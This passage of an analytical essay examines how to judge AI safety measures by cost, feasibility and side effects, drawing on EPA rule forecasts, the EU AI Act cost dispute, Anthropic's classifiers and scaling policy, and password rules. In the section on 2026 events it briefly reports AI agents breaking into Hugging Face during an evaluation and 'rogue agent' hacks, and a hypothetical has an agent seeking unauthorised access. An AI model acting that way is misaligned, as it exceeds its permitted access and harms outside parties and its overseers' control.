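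Simpson doubts that such counts prove bias. A forecast is biased if it is wrong on average, and a few very expensive surprises can balance many small savings. In his example, the total cost is the unit cost multiplied by the number of units, and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average product is 0.25, but about 60% of products are smaller, so a forecaster who correctly gave the average would overestimate in most cases.

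Average ratios of forecast to outcome are misleading for a related reason. If a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, a forecast of 100 is right on average. But the forecast will be either twice the outcome or two-thirds of it, and these ratios average 1.33. A reader who saw only that average would think the forecaster had overestimated the cost by a third.

Simpson's regression on 18 rules with usable figures found no statistically significant bias in the forecasts, though he cautioned that this was a small convenience sample. Individual errors were large in both directions, and forecasts ranged from about a fifth of the later figure to 11 times it. An analyst who routinely discounted cost estimates for AI measures, on the assumption that regulators exaggerate, would therefore have weak evidence of an average bias and would be ignoring how widely the errors vary.

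Economists usually study rules that have good data. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) covers 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 EPA rules. Half of the studies concerned power stations, which report detailed figures to federal agencies, and few of the studies could estimate a rule's total cost. For ten of the 13 rules, companies complied in ways the EPA had not expected. Some paper mills, for instance, cut back on bleached products so that they needed less pollution-control equipment. In eight cases the EPA also misjudged what would happen without the rule, and in six it gave too little weight to new technology.

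Choosing when to start counting is also difficult. In *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* (2018), Fraas and Egorenkov found that printing and paper plants made important cuts in toxic emissions after the EPA published its final rules but before the rules took effect. A study that started counting when the rules took effect would miss those cuts and their cost. Retrospective studies also can't include rules that governments dropped because the forecast cost was too high.

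### What industry knows and what it gains

Regulated companies generally know more than agencies about how they could comply, so agencies depend on them for data. The EPA's contractors often hire industry experts, many of them former employees, to estimate the costs. Any errors these experts make, whether by mistake or because they have an interest in the result, end up in the official figure.

A company that wants to block or weaken a rule benefits from a high estimate of its cost. Early industry estimates for the sulphur dioxide programme ran as high as $1,500 per ton, but by 1999 permits to emit a ton were selling for about $150. In 1997 the economist Hart Hodges compared forecasts with later costs for 12 environmental and workplace rules, concentrating on industry's forecasts. According to Simpson, all 12 forecasts were too high, and 11 were more than double the later cost.

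Companies can also overestimate costs without meaning to mislead. A proposed rule may never take effect, so they have little reason to pay engineers to find the cheapest way to comply. A company's analyst may instead quote the price of equipment already on the market. Harrington and colleagues describe this as a decision not to spend money on the question yet. Similarly, an AI developer asked about a proposed audit might quote the cost of its current manual process, which it has had no reason to automate.

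Companies sometimes have an incentive to understate costs instead. DuPont held patents on several substitutes for CFCs and may have seen the phase-out as a chance to gain market share. A developer that already runs an expensive safeguard might similarly call it affordable for everyone, knowing that a smaller rival would struggle to pay for it. Before accepting a practitioner's estimate, an analyst should ask whether the company would gain or lose from the rule, and whether anyone there has worked out how to comply.

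### The dispute over the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes its main requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software that assesses students. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimated that compliance could add 17% to the cost of a high-risk system. The think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone produced the study for the European Commission. That July, Mueller (2021), who worked for another think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, drew on the study in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* Mueller put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%.

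*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021), the study team's reply, appeared that September. It said Mueller had probably multiplied the 17% by an upper estimate of all European investment in AI. If so, €31 billion implies investment of about €182 billion. But the original study had assumed that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, which lowers the figure to €3.1 billion. The Commission's range of 5 to 15% gives between €1.6 billion and €4.7 billion. The 17% also applied only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. If companies were already doing half of the necessary work, the €3.1 billion would fall to about €1.6 billion.

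Mueller had a reasonable point about how uncertain the 10% was. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), he told a journalist that the debate depended on what fraction of AI systems would count as high-risk. Lawyers could have narrowed this down with people who knew which systems companies were running. But Mueller's report treated whole sectors, including education and health, as high-risk. CEPS pointed out that the proposal covered only particular applications within them.

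The two sides also disagreed about quality management systems, the procedures by which a company controls how it designs, tests and documents its products. Mueller included the cost of setting one up, but Commission staff left it out because they believed most companies making AI systems already had one and that including it would be "misleading". The EPA faced the same problem when it had to guess what factories would do without a rule. A survey of AI companies would have been better evidence than either assumption.

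Mueller's widely quoted figure for small companies, up to €400,000, seems to combine a one-off cost with an annual one. The study had estimated that a quality management system would cost between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up, then €71,400 a year to maintain. CEPS suspected that Mueller had added the highest set-up cost to one year's maintenance, which comes to €401,400. A few months later, in a critique of the Commission's assessment, the German member of the European Parliament Axel Voss described the cost as a one-off of "at least €400,000", although Mueller had given that figure as a maximum.

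Voss (2022) made a better point about wages, noting that AI developers and compliance staff earn much more than the €32 an hour used in the Commission's assessment. Companies had already called that rate too low at workshops in 2020. They know what they pay such people, and outsiders can check the claim against job advertisements. The labour part of the estimate rises in proportion to the wage, so a true rate of €64 would double it.

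Several estimates that looked independent therefore drew on one study. The consultancy Intellera (2022) also built on it to estimate costs for small companies. The study's percentages are disputed, and the UK Government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* points out that it also counted only compliance costs, leaving out effects such as higher consumer prices and market uncertainty.

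There appears to be no published estimate of what companies have paid to meet the high-risk requirements, so nobody can yet say which forecast was closest. Some prices are available, such as the €2,390 a day that BSI (2025), a certification body, charges to assess a quality management system against the Act. The number of days depends partly on how mature the system is. A ten-day assessment would cost €23,900, roughly a tenth of what the study expected a company to spend on setting up such a system. The company's own work costs more, but there is no price list for it.

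### How quickly a measured cost goes out of date

Anthropic's classifiers are a rare case in which a developer has measured a safeguard's cost and published the result. But the 23.7% computing overhead reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* depended on the researchers' choices. They reduced it by building the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku rather than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also assumed an efficient implementation, with techniques such as caching, which avoids repeating work on text the system has already processed.

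If a developer spends $100 million a year on the computing that answers its users, and the classifiers screen everything, an overhead of 23.7% would add $23.7 million. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published a year later, compared four designs, including its own version of the earlier system. The paper judged the design that used the least computing to be the one ready for production. That design starts with a linear probe, a small calculation on the model's internal activity, and its second stage is a combination of classifiers that uses more computing.

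The new bill depends on how much computing this design needs compared with the older system. If it needed half as much, the bill would fall to about $11.9 million. If it needed a tenth, the bill would be about $2.4 million. Anyone who budgeted for 2026 using the 2025 overhead would have overestimated the cost, as the analysts did with scrubbers.

But the total also depends on how much people use the model. If the developer's computing budget grew tenfold while the overhead fell to a tenth, the developer would still spend $23.7 million on screening. Predicting the cost therefore requires forecasting both demand and engineering progress, and outsiders may forecast demand as well as engineers do.

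Refusals appear to have fallen too. The 2025 classifiers added 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations. The successor's rate is 0.05%, or 500 per million queries. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a conversation can contain several queries. If each conversation had only one, the fall would be nearly 90%. If the average were five, the newer system could refuse something in up to 2,500 conversations per million, and the fall could be only about a third.

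The older figure is also imprecise because it rests on only about 19 extra refusals. Another sample of the same size could, by chance, have produced anywhere from about 11 to 30. The sample came from free and Pro users of Claude.ai, so it may not represent businesses that build products on the model.

Costs can also rise. Months after its researchers reported the 0.05% rate, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a far stricter biology classifier. An analyst who extrapolated from the earlier improvement would have missed this, because the change came from a decision about risk rather than from the technology.

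### What formal models add

Economists have also built mathematical models of spending on safety. These can show which unknown quantities an answer depends on. Gan considers a developer that divides its computing power among research into more capable models, safety research and serving customers. A larger share for safety means a smaller share for customers, capability research or both. Gan measures the cost in service lost to customers, not in money.

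Customers lose service immediately when computing is taken from them, and wait longer for better models when it is taken from capability research. In Gan's model, the speed of research depends on the square root of the computing it receives, so halving its share only reduces its speed to about 71%. Slower research gives safety work more time, but also prolongs exposure to models that are already dangerous.

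Whether customers or capability research is the better source of computing depends on what happens to the research chips when the period of rapid progress ends. With Gan's baseline figures, customers are the better source if they will receive more than 63.5% of all computing afterwards. They start with 45%, and capability research has 50%. If all the research chips could later serve customers, the customers' share would rise to 95%, and they should give up computing now. If none of the chips could be converted, their share would stay at 45%, and capability research should contribute too. Someone who runs data centres would have a better idea than an economist of whether the chips could be converted.

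The model depends on many assumptions like this one. Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which rapid progress lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. In the model, diverting computing from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers that chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan says these results depend on judgements about risk, and nobody has measured how much a given amount of computing improves safety.

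The choice between the two sources does not depend on the starting probability of catastrophe, so people who disagree about the danger could still agree on which source to use. It depends heavily on the share of computing that goes to capability research. Above 64%, capability research becomes the cheaper source even if every chip could later serve customers. Gan reports that, according to one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That would reverse the baseline answer, provided that most of the 73% is capability research. The company's staff could check whether it is, though the accounts alone may not show this.

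## Judging whether a measure can be carried out

A company may be able to pay for a safety measure and still fail to carry it out. Technical feasibility depends on whether the necessary tools exist and work well enough. Organisational feasibility depends on whether a particular company or agency can find the people, time and internal agreement to use them. Political feasibility depends on whether those with the power to adopt a measure will adopt it and keep it once it becomes inconvenient.

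An engineer may know that a classifier works well enough but not whether a legislature would require one. An analyst who calls a measure "feasible" has often established only one of the three kinds of feasibility.

### The Oakland jobs programme

The classic study of organisational failure is *Implementation* (1973), by the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky. In 1966 the US Economic Development Administration promised Oakland, California, about $23 million for public works, chiefly an aircraft hangar and a marine terminal. The agency expected these projects to create about 3,000 jobs, mainly for unemployed people from minorities. It had the money and hardly anyone opposed the aim, but three years later it had spent only a small part of the money and few of the jobs existed.

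The agency, the port, an airline and several other bodies all wanted the programme, but they had different priorities, deadlines and rules, and any of them could hold up the work. Pressman and Wildavsky found no single dispute to blame. They counted 30 decisions that needed 70 separate agreements. If each agreement independently has a 99% chance of success, the chance of getting all 70 is about 49% (0.99^70). At 95% each, it is about 3%.

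This arithmetic seems to underestimate the chance of success, since governments do carry out many long programmes. In *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox* (1982), Elinor Bowen pointed out that officials can go back to someone who has refused, and can settle several agreements in one negotiation. If every step allows a second, independent attempt, a 95% chance of success at each step becomes 99.75%, because both attempts fail only once in 400 cases. The chance of completing all 70 steps then rises from 3% to 84%.

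### Twelve agreements inside an AI company

AI safeguards also need many people's cooperation. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety policy, describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) the work needed to make the company's models even moderately resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Staff had to build classifiers into the systems that serve users, keep those systems fast and cheap, and update them as the classifiers changed. They also had to handle complaints from blocked customers, decide who should be exempt, and get partners that offer the models on other platforms to run the same classifiers. The work involved departments with different managers and priorities, and many of the people were busy with other tasks.

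Suppose that each of these six tasks needs two teams to agree, and that each of the 12 agreements has a 95% chance. The safeguard then has a 54% chance of working as planned. If every team can be asked a second time, and its second answer is independent of its first, the chance rises to 97%. If a manager instead settles the 12 agreements in four meetings, each with a 95% chance of success, the chance rises to 81%.

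The weak assumption here is that a second attempt at a step is independent of the first. A security team that refuses because it has no spare staff will probably refuse again next week. The last row of the table therefore assumes that a second attempt succeeds for only half of the steps that fail the first time.

| Chance of success at each step | All 12 steps succeed | All 70 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
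| 99%, one attempt | 89% | 49% |
| 95%, one attempt | 54% | 3% |
| 95%, with a second independent attempt | 97% | 84% |
| 95%, where a second attempt rescues half the failures | 74% | 17% |

Anyone can do this multiplication, but the answer depends on which steps are likely to fail and whether a refusal is final, and people inside the company are more likely to know these things. Second attempts also take time, which a developer with a release date may not have. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with the policy, met regularly with people from many departments to coordinate the work on jailbreaks, an approach that resembles Bowen's bundling.

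Agreements between companies are harder to retry. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause some of its work, and that other developers, once notified, should pause related work too. They would resume only after meeting safety thresholds. If four other developers each have an 80% chance of complying, all four will comply only 41% of the time. Someone could ask a reluctant company again a month later, but by then the company would have trained its model for another month.

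### Starting from the person who does the work

Even when every team agrees to a measure, front-line staff decide much of what it means in practice. Michael Lipsky described this in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a study of public employees such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers. These employees have more cases than they can handle properly, so they develop shortcuts, which in effect become the policy for the people they deal with.

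An AI company's exemptions for biologists probably work similarly. A written rule may require staff to confirm that a laboratory is legitimate, but someone with ten minutes per application might check little more than whether the laboratory belongs to a well-known university. Two companies with the same rule could therefore admit quite different users. Publicity can restrain this discretion. Karnofsky recalls that when Anthropic staff considered changing the classifiers or granting an exemption, somebody often pointed out that they would have to explain the decision in the next update to a public report on the safeguards.

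Richard Elmore's *Backward Mapping* (1979) offers a way to design policy with these people in mind. Policymakers usually start with a goal, assign duties to an agency and work down to the front line. Elmore proposed starting at the lowest level, with the specific behaviour that makes a policy necessary. The designer then works upwards, asking what people at each level could do about that behaviour and what they would need in order to do it.

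Suppose a law required AI companies to report near misses. Working from the top down, a ministry might choose a regulator and set a 72-hour deadline. Working backwards, it would start with an engineer on a night shift who notices an AI agent trying to access a system without permission. She has to recognise this as reportable, have logs that show what happened, and trust that reporting it will not damage her career. Her manager needs the authority to send the report without weeks of legal review, and the regulator needs someone who can read the logs. After working through these steps, the ministry might decide that training and common log formats matter more than the deadline.

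Elmore's method needs behaviour that people can observe, but many AI safety measures concern dangers that have not yet appeared. It also gives operators a lot of influence, and they may describe a measure they dislike as impossible. The political scientist Paul Sabatier objected in 1986 that this kind of research tends to exaggerate how far front-line staff can frustrate central policymakers. A legislature can change what operators find practical, for instance by paying for more staff or fining companies that do not comply.

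Jennifer Pahlka, a former White House deputy chief technology officer, describes the opposite mistake in *Recoding America* (2023). She argues that American officials write rules without involving the people who must build the software and process the claims, and that those people have little chance to report problems to those above them. During the pandemic she worked on the backlog at California's unemployment office. One claims processor who had worked there for 17 years kept apologising that he was too new to answer her team's questions. So many rules had accumulated that only longer-serving colleagues understood the difficult claims, and new recruits could not quickly clear the backlog.

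Pahlka's cases come from government benefits and software, so applying them to AI is an inference. But AI companies are starting to face overlapping obligations. California, New York and the European Union now each have requirements for frontier safety frameworks, and Anthropic keeps a compliance document for these legal duties separate from its voluntary policy. Each requirement may be easy to meet alone, but the staff who have to meet them all would be the first to notice if the combination became unworkable.

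### What two expert surveys measured

Two surveys are often cited as evidence that experts consider AI safety measures practical. Both are now mainly of historical interest, because they came before companies had much experience with the measures.

*Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) reports a survey on what leading AI companies should do. It was sent to 92 experts, and 51 responded to its 50 statements. Almost all agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a model, test for dangerous capabilities and commission outside audits. Respondents who worked at the companies agreed with the statements more, on average, than those from universities or civil society. However, the survey asked what companies *should* do, and a person can support an audit without knowing who would carry it out. Respondents from the companies may also have been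 unusually interested in safety.

A year later, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked about feasibility directly. They surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures, and at least 91% considered each measure technically feasible. But the experts were asked to rate each measure's effectiveness, and were counted as considering it feasible unless they indicated that it was not yet technically feasible. The 91% may therefore include experts who had no opinion on feasibility.

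Uuk and colleagues also set aside the other two kinds of feasibility in their survey by assuming that the measures would be legally required, well executed and overseen by competent regulators. They list this among the study's limitations and recommend research on resource constraints, regulatory capacity and organisational culture.

Neither survey shows how many of its respondents had operated the measures they judged. Uuk and colleagues chose people for influential publications, leadership in professional organisations and participation in major conferences. Only six of them (7.9%) worked in industry. That figure is a poor proxy for operating experience, since people in industry may never have run a safeguard and some of the academics may have. There appears to be no newer survey in which the people who operate these measures judge them.

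Companies have since tried two of the measures in the 2024 survey. Of the experts surveyed, 98% thought filters on a model's inputs and outputs were technically feasible, and 97% thought the same of "intolerable risk thresholds", which are clear limits, set by a third party, that would trigger an immediate halt. Anthropic has built filters that work on live traffic. It also set its own thresholds, but often could not tell whether a model had crossed them.

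### Anthropic's scaling policy from 2023 to 2026

The thresholds were part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The original version, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards once a model reached a certain capability, such as knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Each set of safeguards was called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. The company described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left higher levels mostly undefined.

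In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The commitment always had an escape clause, which at first covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a catastrophe. The second version of the policy broadened the clause to let Anthropic relax its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

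Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic still promised to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did, but moved more demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also began publishing regular risk reports and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of public but non-binding goals.

Anthropic (2026) reported that part of its old policy had worked. The company activated ASL-3 in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost, and it developed better classifiers because it had to comply. The thresholds worked less well. Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer trial in real laboratories, but the results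 were ambiguous, and more powerful models appear before such studies finish.

Anthropic also argued that it might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that Security Level 5, the strictest of RAND's security standards, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The company had hoped governments would be ready to coordinate by the time models became that capable, but political priorities had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

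Karnofsky adds a reason that outsiders could hardly have observed. Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to stop training new models if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he did not want its risk assessments to depend on resisting that pressure.

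Karnofsky also describes how the original goals were set. In 2023, before he worked at Anthropic, he helped the evaluation organisation METR develop the idea of such policies. They derived the goals from abstract views about which safeguards would make the risk low, without asking what a company could achieve. He assumed that companies knew better than he did what was achievable and would object to anything that was not. He did not expect people to treat the policy as a hard commitment that was very difficult to revise. As an outside analyst, he had relied on practitioners to correct his proposal, but no correction came for more than two years.

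For the new roadmap, staff asked who would need to be involved in each goal and whether those people thought it was doable, which is close to Elmore's method. The one early result comes from Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. According to that document, the company set a goal in February 2026 to find jailbreaks with an internal method at least as well as all participants in its public bug bounty combined. It had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027, and met the goal in October 2026. Anthropic judged its own success, and the early finish could also mean that the goal was too easy.

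### Whether the pledge was impossible or only costly

Critics of version 3.0 thought Anthropic was getting out of an inconvenient promise. Futurism suggested that the company might be following the same path as its rivals, and quoted Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who had told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first, mainly because dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They later became more positive because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it better for a company to admit its constraints than to retain a commitment it would not follow.

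Practice revealed one kind of infeasibility. People who ran tests to determine whether a model had crossed a threshold found that the results could be ambiguous. Before anyone had tried to apply the thresholds, it was reasonable to expect the tests to give a clear answer. Analysts could have suspected the problem, but they probably could not have known how wide the range of ambiguous results would be.

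The difficulty of the higher security levels, by contrast, was expected. Anthropic says it recognised from the beginning that it would probably find some later safeguards difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and Karnofsky says he already doubted that a company could soon protect its models from state attackers. The RAND quotation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it concerns Level 5. Williams and Freund identify the standard that Anthropic moved to its industry recommendations as Level 4, which is also meant to stop theft by states. Karnofsky, however, makes the broader claim that there is no plausible way to withstand state-backed attackers within about two years, except by pausing development, possibly for years, or by restricting use so heavily that the effect would be similar.

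Anthropic could have kept its word by stopping. It decided that stopping alone would be a mistake, because competitors would continue and the public case for alarm was too weak to make governments act. This was a judgement about how others would behave, and the company would also have lost money by pausing. Karnofsky says that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, and that neither a recent rise in risk nor a sudden realisation about regulation prompted it. On his account, the incentives had not changed much. The company had come closer to having to give something up to keep its promise.

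Version 3.0 left out some measures that would have been easy to carry out. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of safety staff, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. Both would have required fairly few resources, and neither depends on competitors, so infeasibility does not explain why they were left out.

Events later in 2026 also tested the claim that no company could slow down alone. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear to have suggested this around the time of version 3.0. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,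 said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own.

In November Anthropic went further and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, this time without an incident prompting it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. This is weak evidence about the cost of the delay, since share prices can move for many reasons, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on "costly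 delays" from holding back models.

These pauses show that a developer can stop some of its work for weeks without being legally obliged to. They make it harder to call every unilateral pause unrealistic, but they do not show that a developer could stop for years, which Karnofsky thought the old policy might require. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks pacing AI means giving a company enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed length of delay. Under such a rule, feasibility would depend on how long each standard takes to meet, which engineers can estimate better than they can predict geopolitics.

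The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists three revisions in the 29 months before version 3.0 and four more by July 2026. Frequent revision lets a company correct impractical rules sooner, but outsiders have to check whether each change corrects a rule or weakens it.

### Whether political will is the obstacle

Some advocates of AI regulation argued in 2026 that the main obstacle was a lack of political will. They said researchers already know of dozens of fairly cheap measures that companies and governments do not adopt. If this is right, arguments about feasibility are mostly a distraction, and analysts should spend their time persuading people.

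*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides the best systematic evidence for the argument. The researchers scored 12 companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among its peers would score 54%. At least one competitor had already committed to each of those practices, so the other companies can't easily call them impossible.

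The gap between the median and this combined best score varied by subject.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practice of all 12 companies combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The political-will argument is strongest for governance. Other industries have long had risk officers and internal auditors, yet seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. The argument is weaker for risk analysis, where combining the companies' best practices would still score only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the methods needed for this are still being developed. Overall, a median company that adopted all its peers' best practices would close less than half the gap to a full score.

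Even the 54% may be optimistic, because Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down, which they warn may differ from what the companies do. Anthropic's pledge to pause was a written commitment too. No company has shown that it can adopt all of the best practices at once, and each additional practice requires more agreements.

Inside a company, the will to do something is difficult to separate from the ability to organise it. Karnofsky thinks that without a public goal, some people at Anthropic would have made resistance to jailbreaks a priority, others would not, and the result would have been weak. Because of the policy, everyone knew that the company's leadership supported the goal, which made it easier to get help from busy departments. Leadership's commitment mattered a great deal in that case, but only because somebody then coordinated the work. Karnofsky remains unsure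 whether the goal deserved all the effort it received.

A willing company can also run into obstacles it did not foresee. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the promise but judges that it has not fully held up in practice, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. He also doubts that anyone could specify a mandatory risk report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game.

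Proving that a measure works can create political will. In Karnofsky's experience, policymakers care a great deal about which safety practices are possible without unduly slowing the industry, so it is easier to require something that developers already do. Several companies now use classifiers similar to Anthropic's to guard against biological misuse, which should make it easier for a legislature to require them. An engineer who makes a safeguard cheaper may therefore do as much as a campaigner to get it required by law. The danger is that legislators will require only what companies are already comfortable doing.

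Measures that would slow AI development as a whole depend more on will, and people disagree about whose will is needed. In July 2026, Axios described the AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing ahead whatever the other does, although both would prefer that everyone slowed down. Karnofsky rejects this description because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. An agreement that companies could verify might be enough to resolve a prisoner's dilemma, but if Karnofsky is right, some companies would not want the agreement and a government would have to impose it.

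Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for slower development but says that stopping or pausing it is "both infeasible and undesirable". Infeasibility and undesirability are separate objections. Thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included all relevant parties. If he would not, evidence that a pause is feasible could not change his mind.

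Voluntary and compulsory versions of a measure can differ widely, as Amodei's proposed waiting period shows. He suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. The trial should show how Anthropic's researchers cope with a two-week wait, but not whether its competitors would accept a wait of two or three months.

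## Foreseeing side effects

A safety measure can be affordable and workable and still do unintended harm. Side effects are harder to judge through analysis alone than cost or feasibility. To assess cost or feasibility, an analyst can start by listing the tasks a rule creates or the agreements it needs. There is no similar list for side effects, because they depend on how people change their behaviour once the rule exists and on work that the people who wrote it may not know about.

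The sociologist Robert Merton's *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936) gives several reasons why actions have unforeseen effects. People often have to act before they know enough, or they assume that what worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so much that they ignore other effects, or feel bound by their values to act regardless of the consequences. A public prediction can also change the behaviour it describes. Merton thought Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers had encouraged them to organise, which slowed the trend. Practitioners are prone to these problems too, and more research would help with only some of them. Merton also pointed out that unforeseen effects are not always bad.

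### Work that the description leaves out

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott describes how German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of Norway spruce, which were easier to count and fell. The first crop grew very well, partly because it drew on soil that the old forest had built up. Later plantings did worse, but the decline took about a century to become clear. Forest workers could have missed it as easily as officials, because practitioners are also poor at noticing gradual change.

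Scott's other examples concern knowledge that workers use every day. Paris taxi drivers sometimes protested by obeying every article of the traffic code, which brought the centre of the city to a halt. Traffic normally flowed because drivers used judgement in applying the code. But Scott chose cases of failure, so an analyst cannot use his book to estimate how often planned changes go wrong.

Safety scientists such as Erik Hollnagel distinguish work as imagined from work as done. The first is the job as managers, designers and procedure writers picture it, and the second is what people actually do when they face interruptions, missing tools and conflicting goals. An AI company's procedure might require a second engineer to review every change to a classifier, when in fact a busy colleague approves most changes after reading a summary. A law that required a third engineer to review each change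 might then make the first two less careful. People are not always right to depart from a procedure, but an analyst who does not know about the departures cannot predict a new rule's side effects.

### The password rules

Password rules have the best-documented side effects of any security rule. In December 2003 the White House budget office asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for technical guidance on how people should prove their identity online, according to a NIST (2004) bulletin. Bill Burr, a manager at NIST, wrote the guidance's appendix on passwords. The draft (NIST, 2004) is marked January 2004, though newspapers date the appendix to 2003.

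In *The Man Who Wrote Those Password Rules Has a New Tip* (2017), Burr told the Wall Street Journal that he had wanted to base his advice on real passwords and asked NIST's own computer administrators for them. They refused on privacy grounds and "were appalled I even asked". Under pressure to publish quickly, he relied heavily on a white paper from the mid-1980s. An analyst who asks an AI company for its users' refused requests may also be turned down on privacy grounds, with good reason.

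NIST had no passwords to study, so the appendix estimated their strength from experiments by the mathematician Claude Shannon, in which people guessed the next letter of an English text. It measured strength in bits of entropy, where a password chosen at random from 2^k possibilities has k bits and each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. The 2006 edition of NIST's *Electronic Authentication Guideline* allots 4 bits to the first character and 2 to each of the next seven, which gives an eight-character password 18 bits. Requiring capitals and symbols adds 6 bits, and checking the password against a dictionary of common choices adds up to 6 more, for a total of up to 30. By NIST's estimate, then, requiring capitals and symbols made a password about 64 times (2^6) harder to guess.

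Yet in the same appendix, Burr predicted how people would get round the rule. He assumed they would comply "in the simplest and most predictable manner", with a capital at the start, punctuation at the end or a dollar sign in place of an "s". He also warned that if rules made passwords look random, people would write them down and stick them to their monitors. He foresaw the right side effects, but he had no data on how much of the 6-bit benefit they would cancel. He called his method "a very rough rule of thumb", but that warning had little effect on the companies and agencies that copied the rules.

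The other hated rule, a new password every 90 days, is harder to trace to this document. Reilly (2017), in *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong*, attributes it to Burr, as the Journal does. But in the worked examples in the 2004 draft and the 2006 edition, people change passwords every two, five or ten years. NIST's calculations gave little reason to change them more often. For one common level of security, the 2006 edition allowed an attacker a 1 in 16,384 (2^14) chance of guessing a password during its life. A 30-bit password could therefore withstand 2^30 ÷ 2^14 = 65,536 guesses. If an account locked for a day after six failures, an attacker would need about 30 years to make that many guesses.

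Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers at University College London, cites the computer scientist Gene Spafford, who traced the practice of frequent password changes to un-networked military mainframes of the 1970s.

### What users did with the rules

Evidence about users' behaviour was already in print when Burr wrote. According to Bentham's Gaze, accountants at the telecoms company BT had asked for a study because the cost of helping staff with password problems was tripling every year. *Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999) was based on 139 questionnaires, about half from one technology company, and interviews with 30 people there and at a construction company.

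Half of the questionnaire respondents said they wrote passwords down, and the other half left the question blank. Half of all respondents used linked passwords, such as name1, name2 and name3, to cope with forced changes. One employee said he had to write his password down because he was "forced into changing it every month". Adams and Sasse concluded from users' reports that frequent changes reduced security overall, but they did not measure how easy the passwords were to guess.

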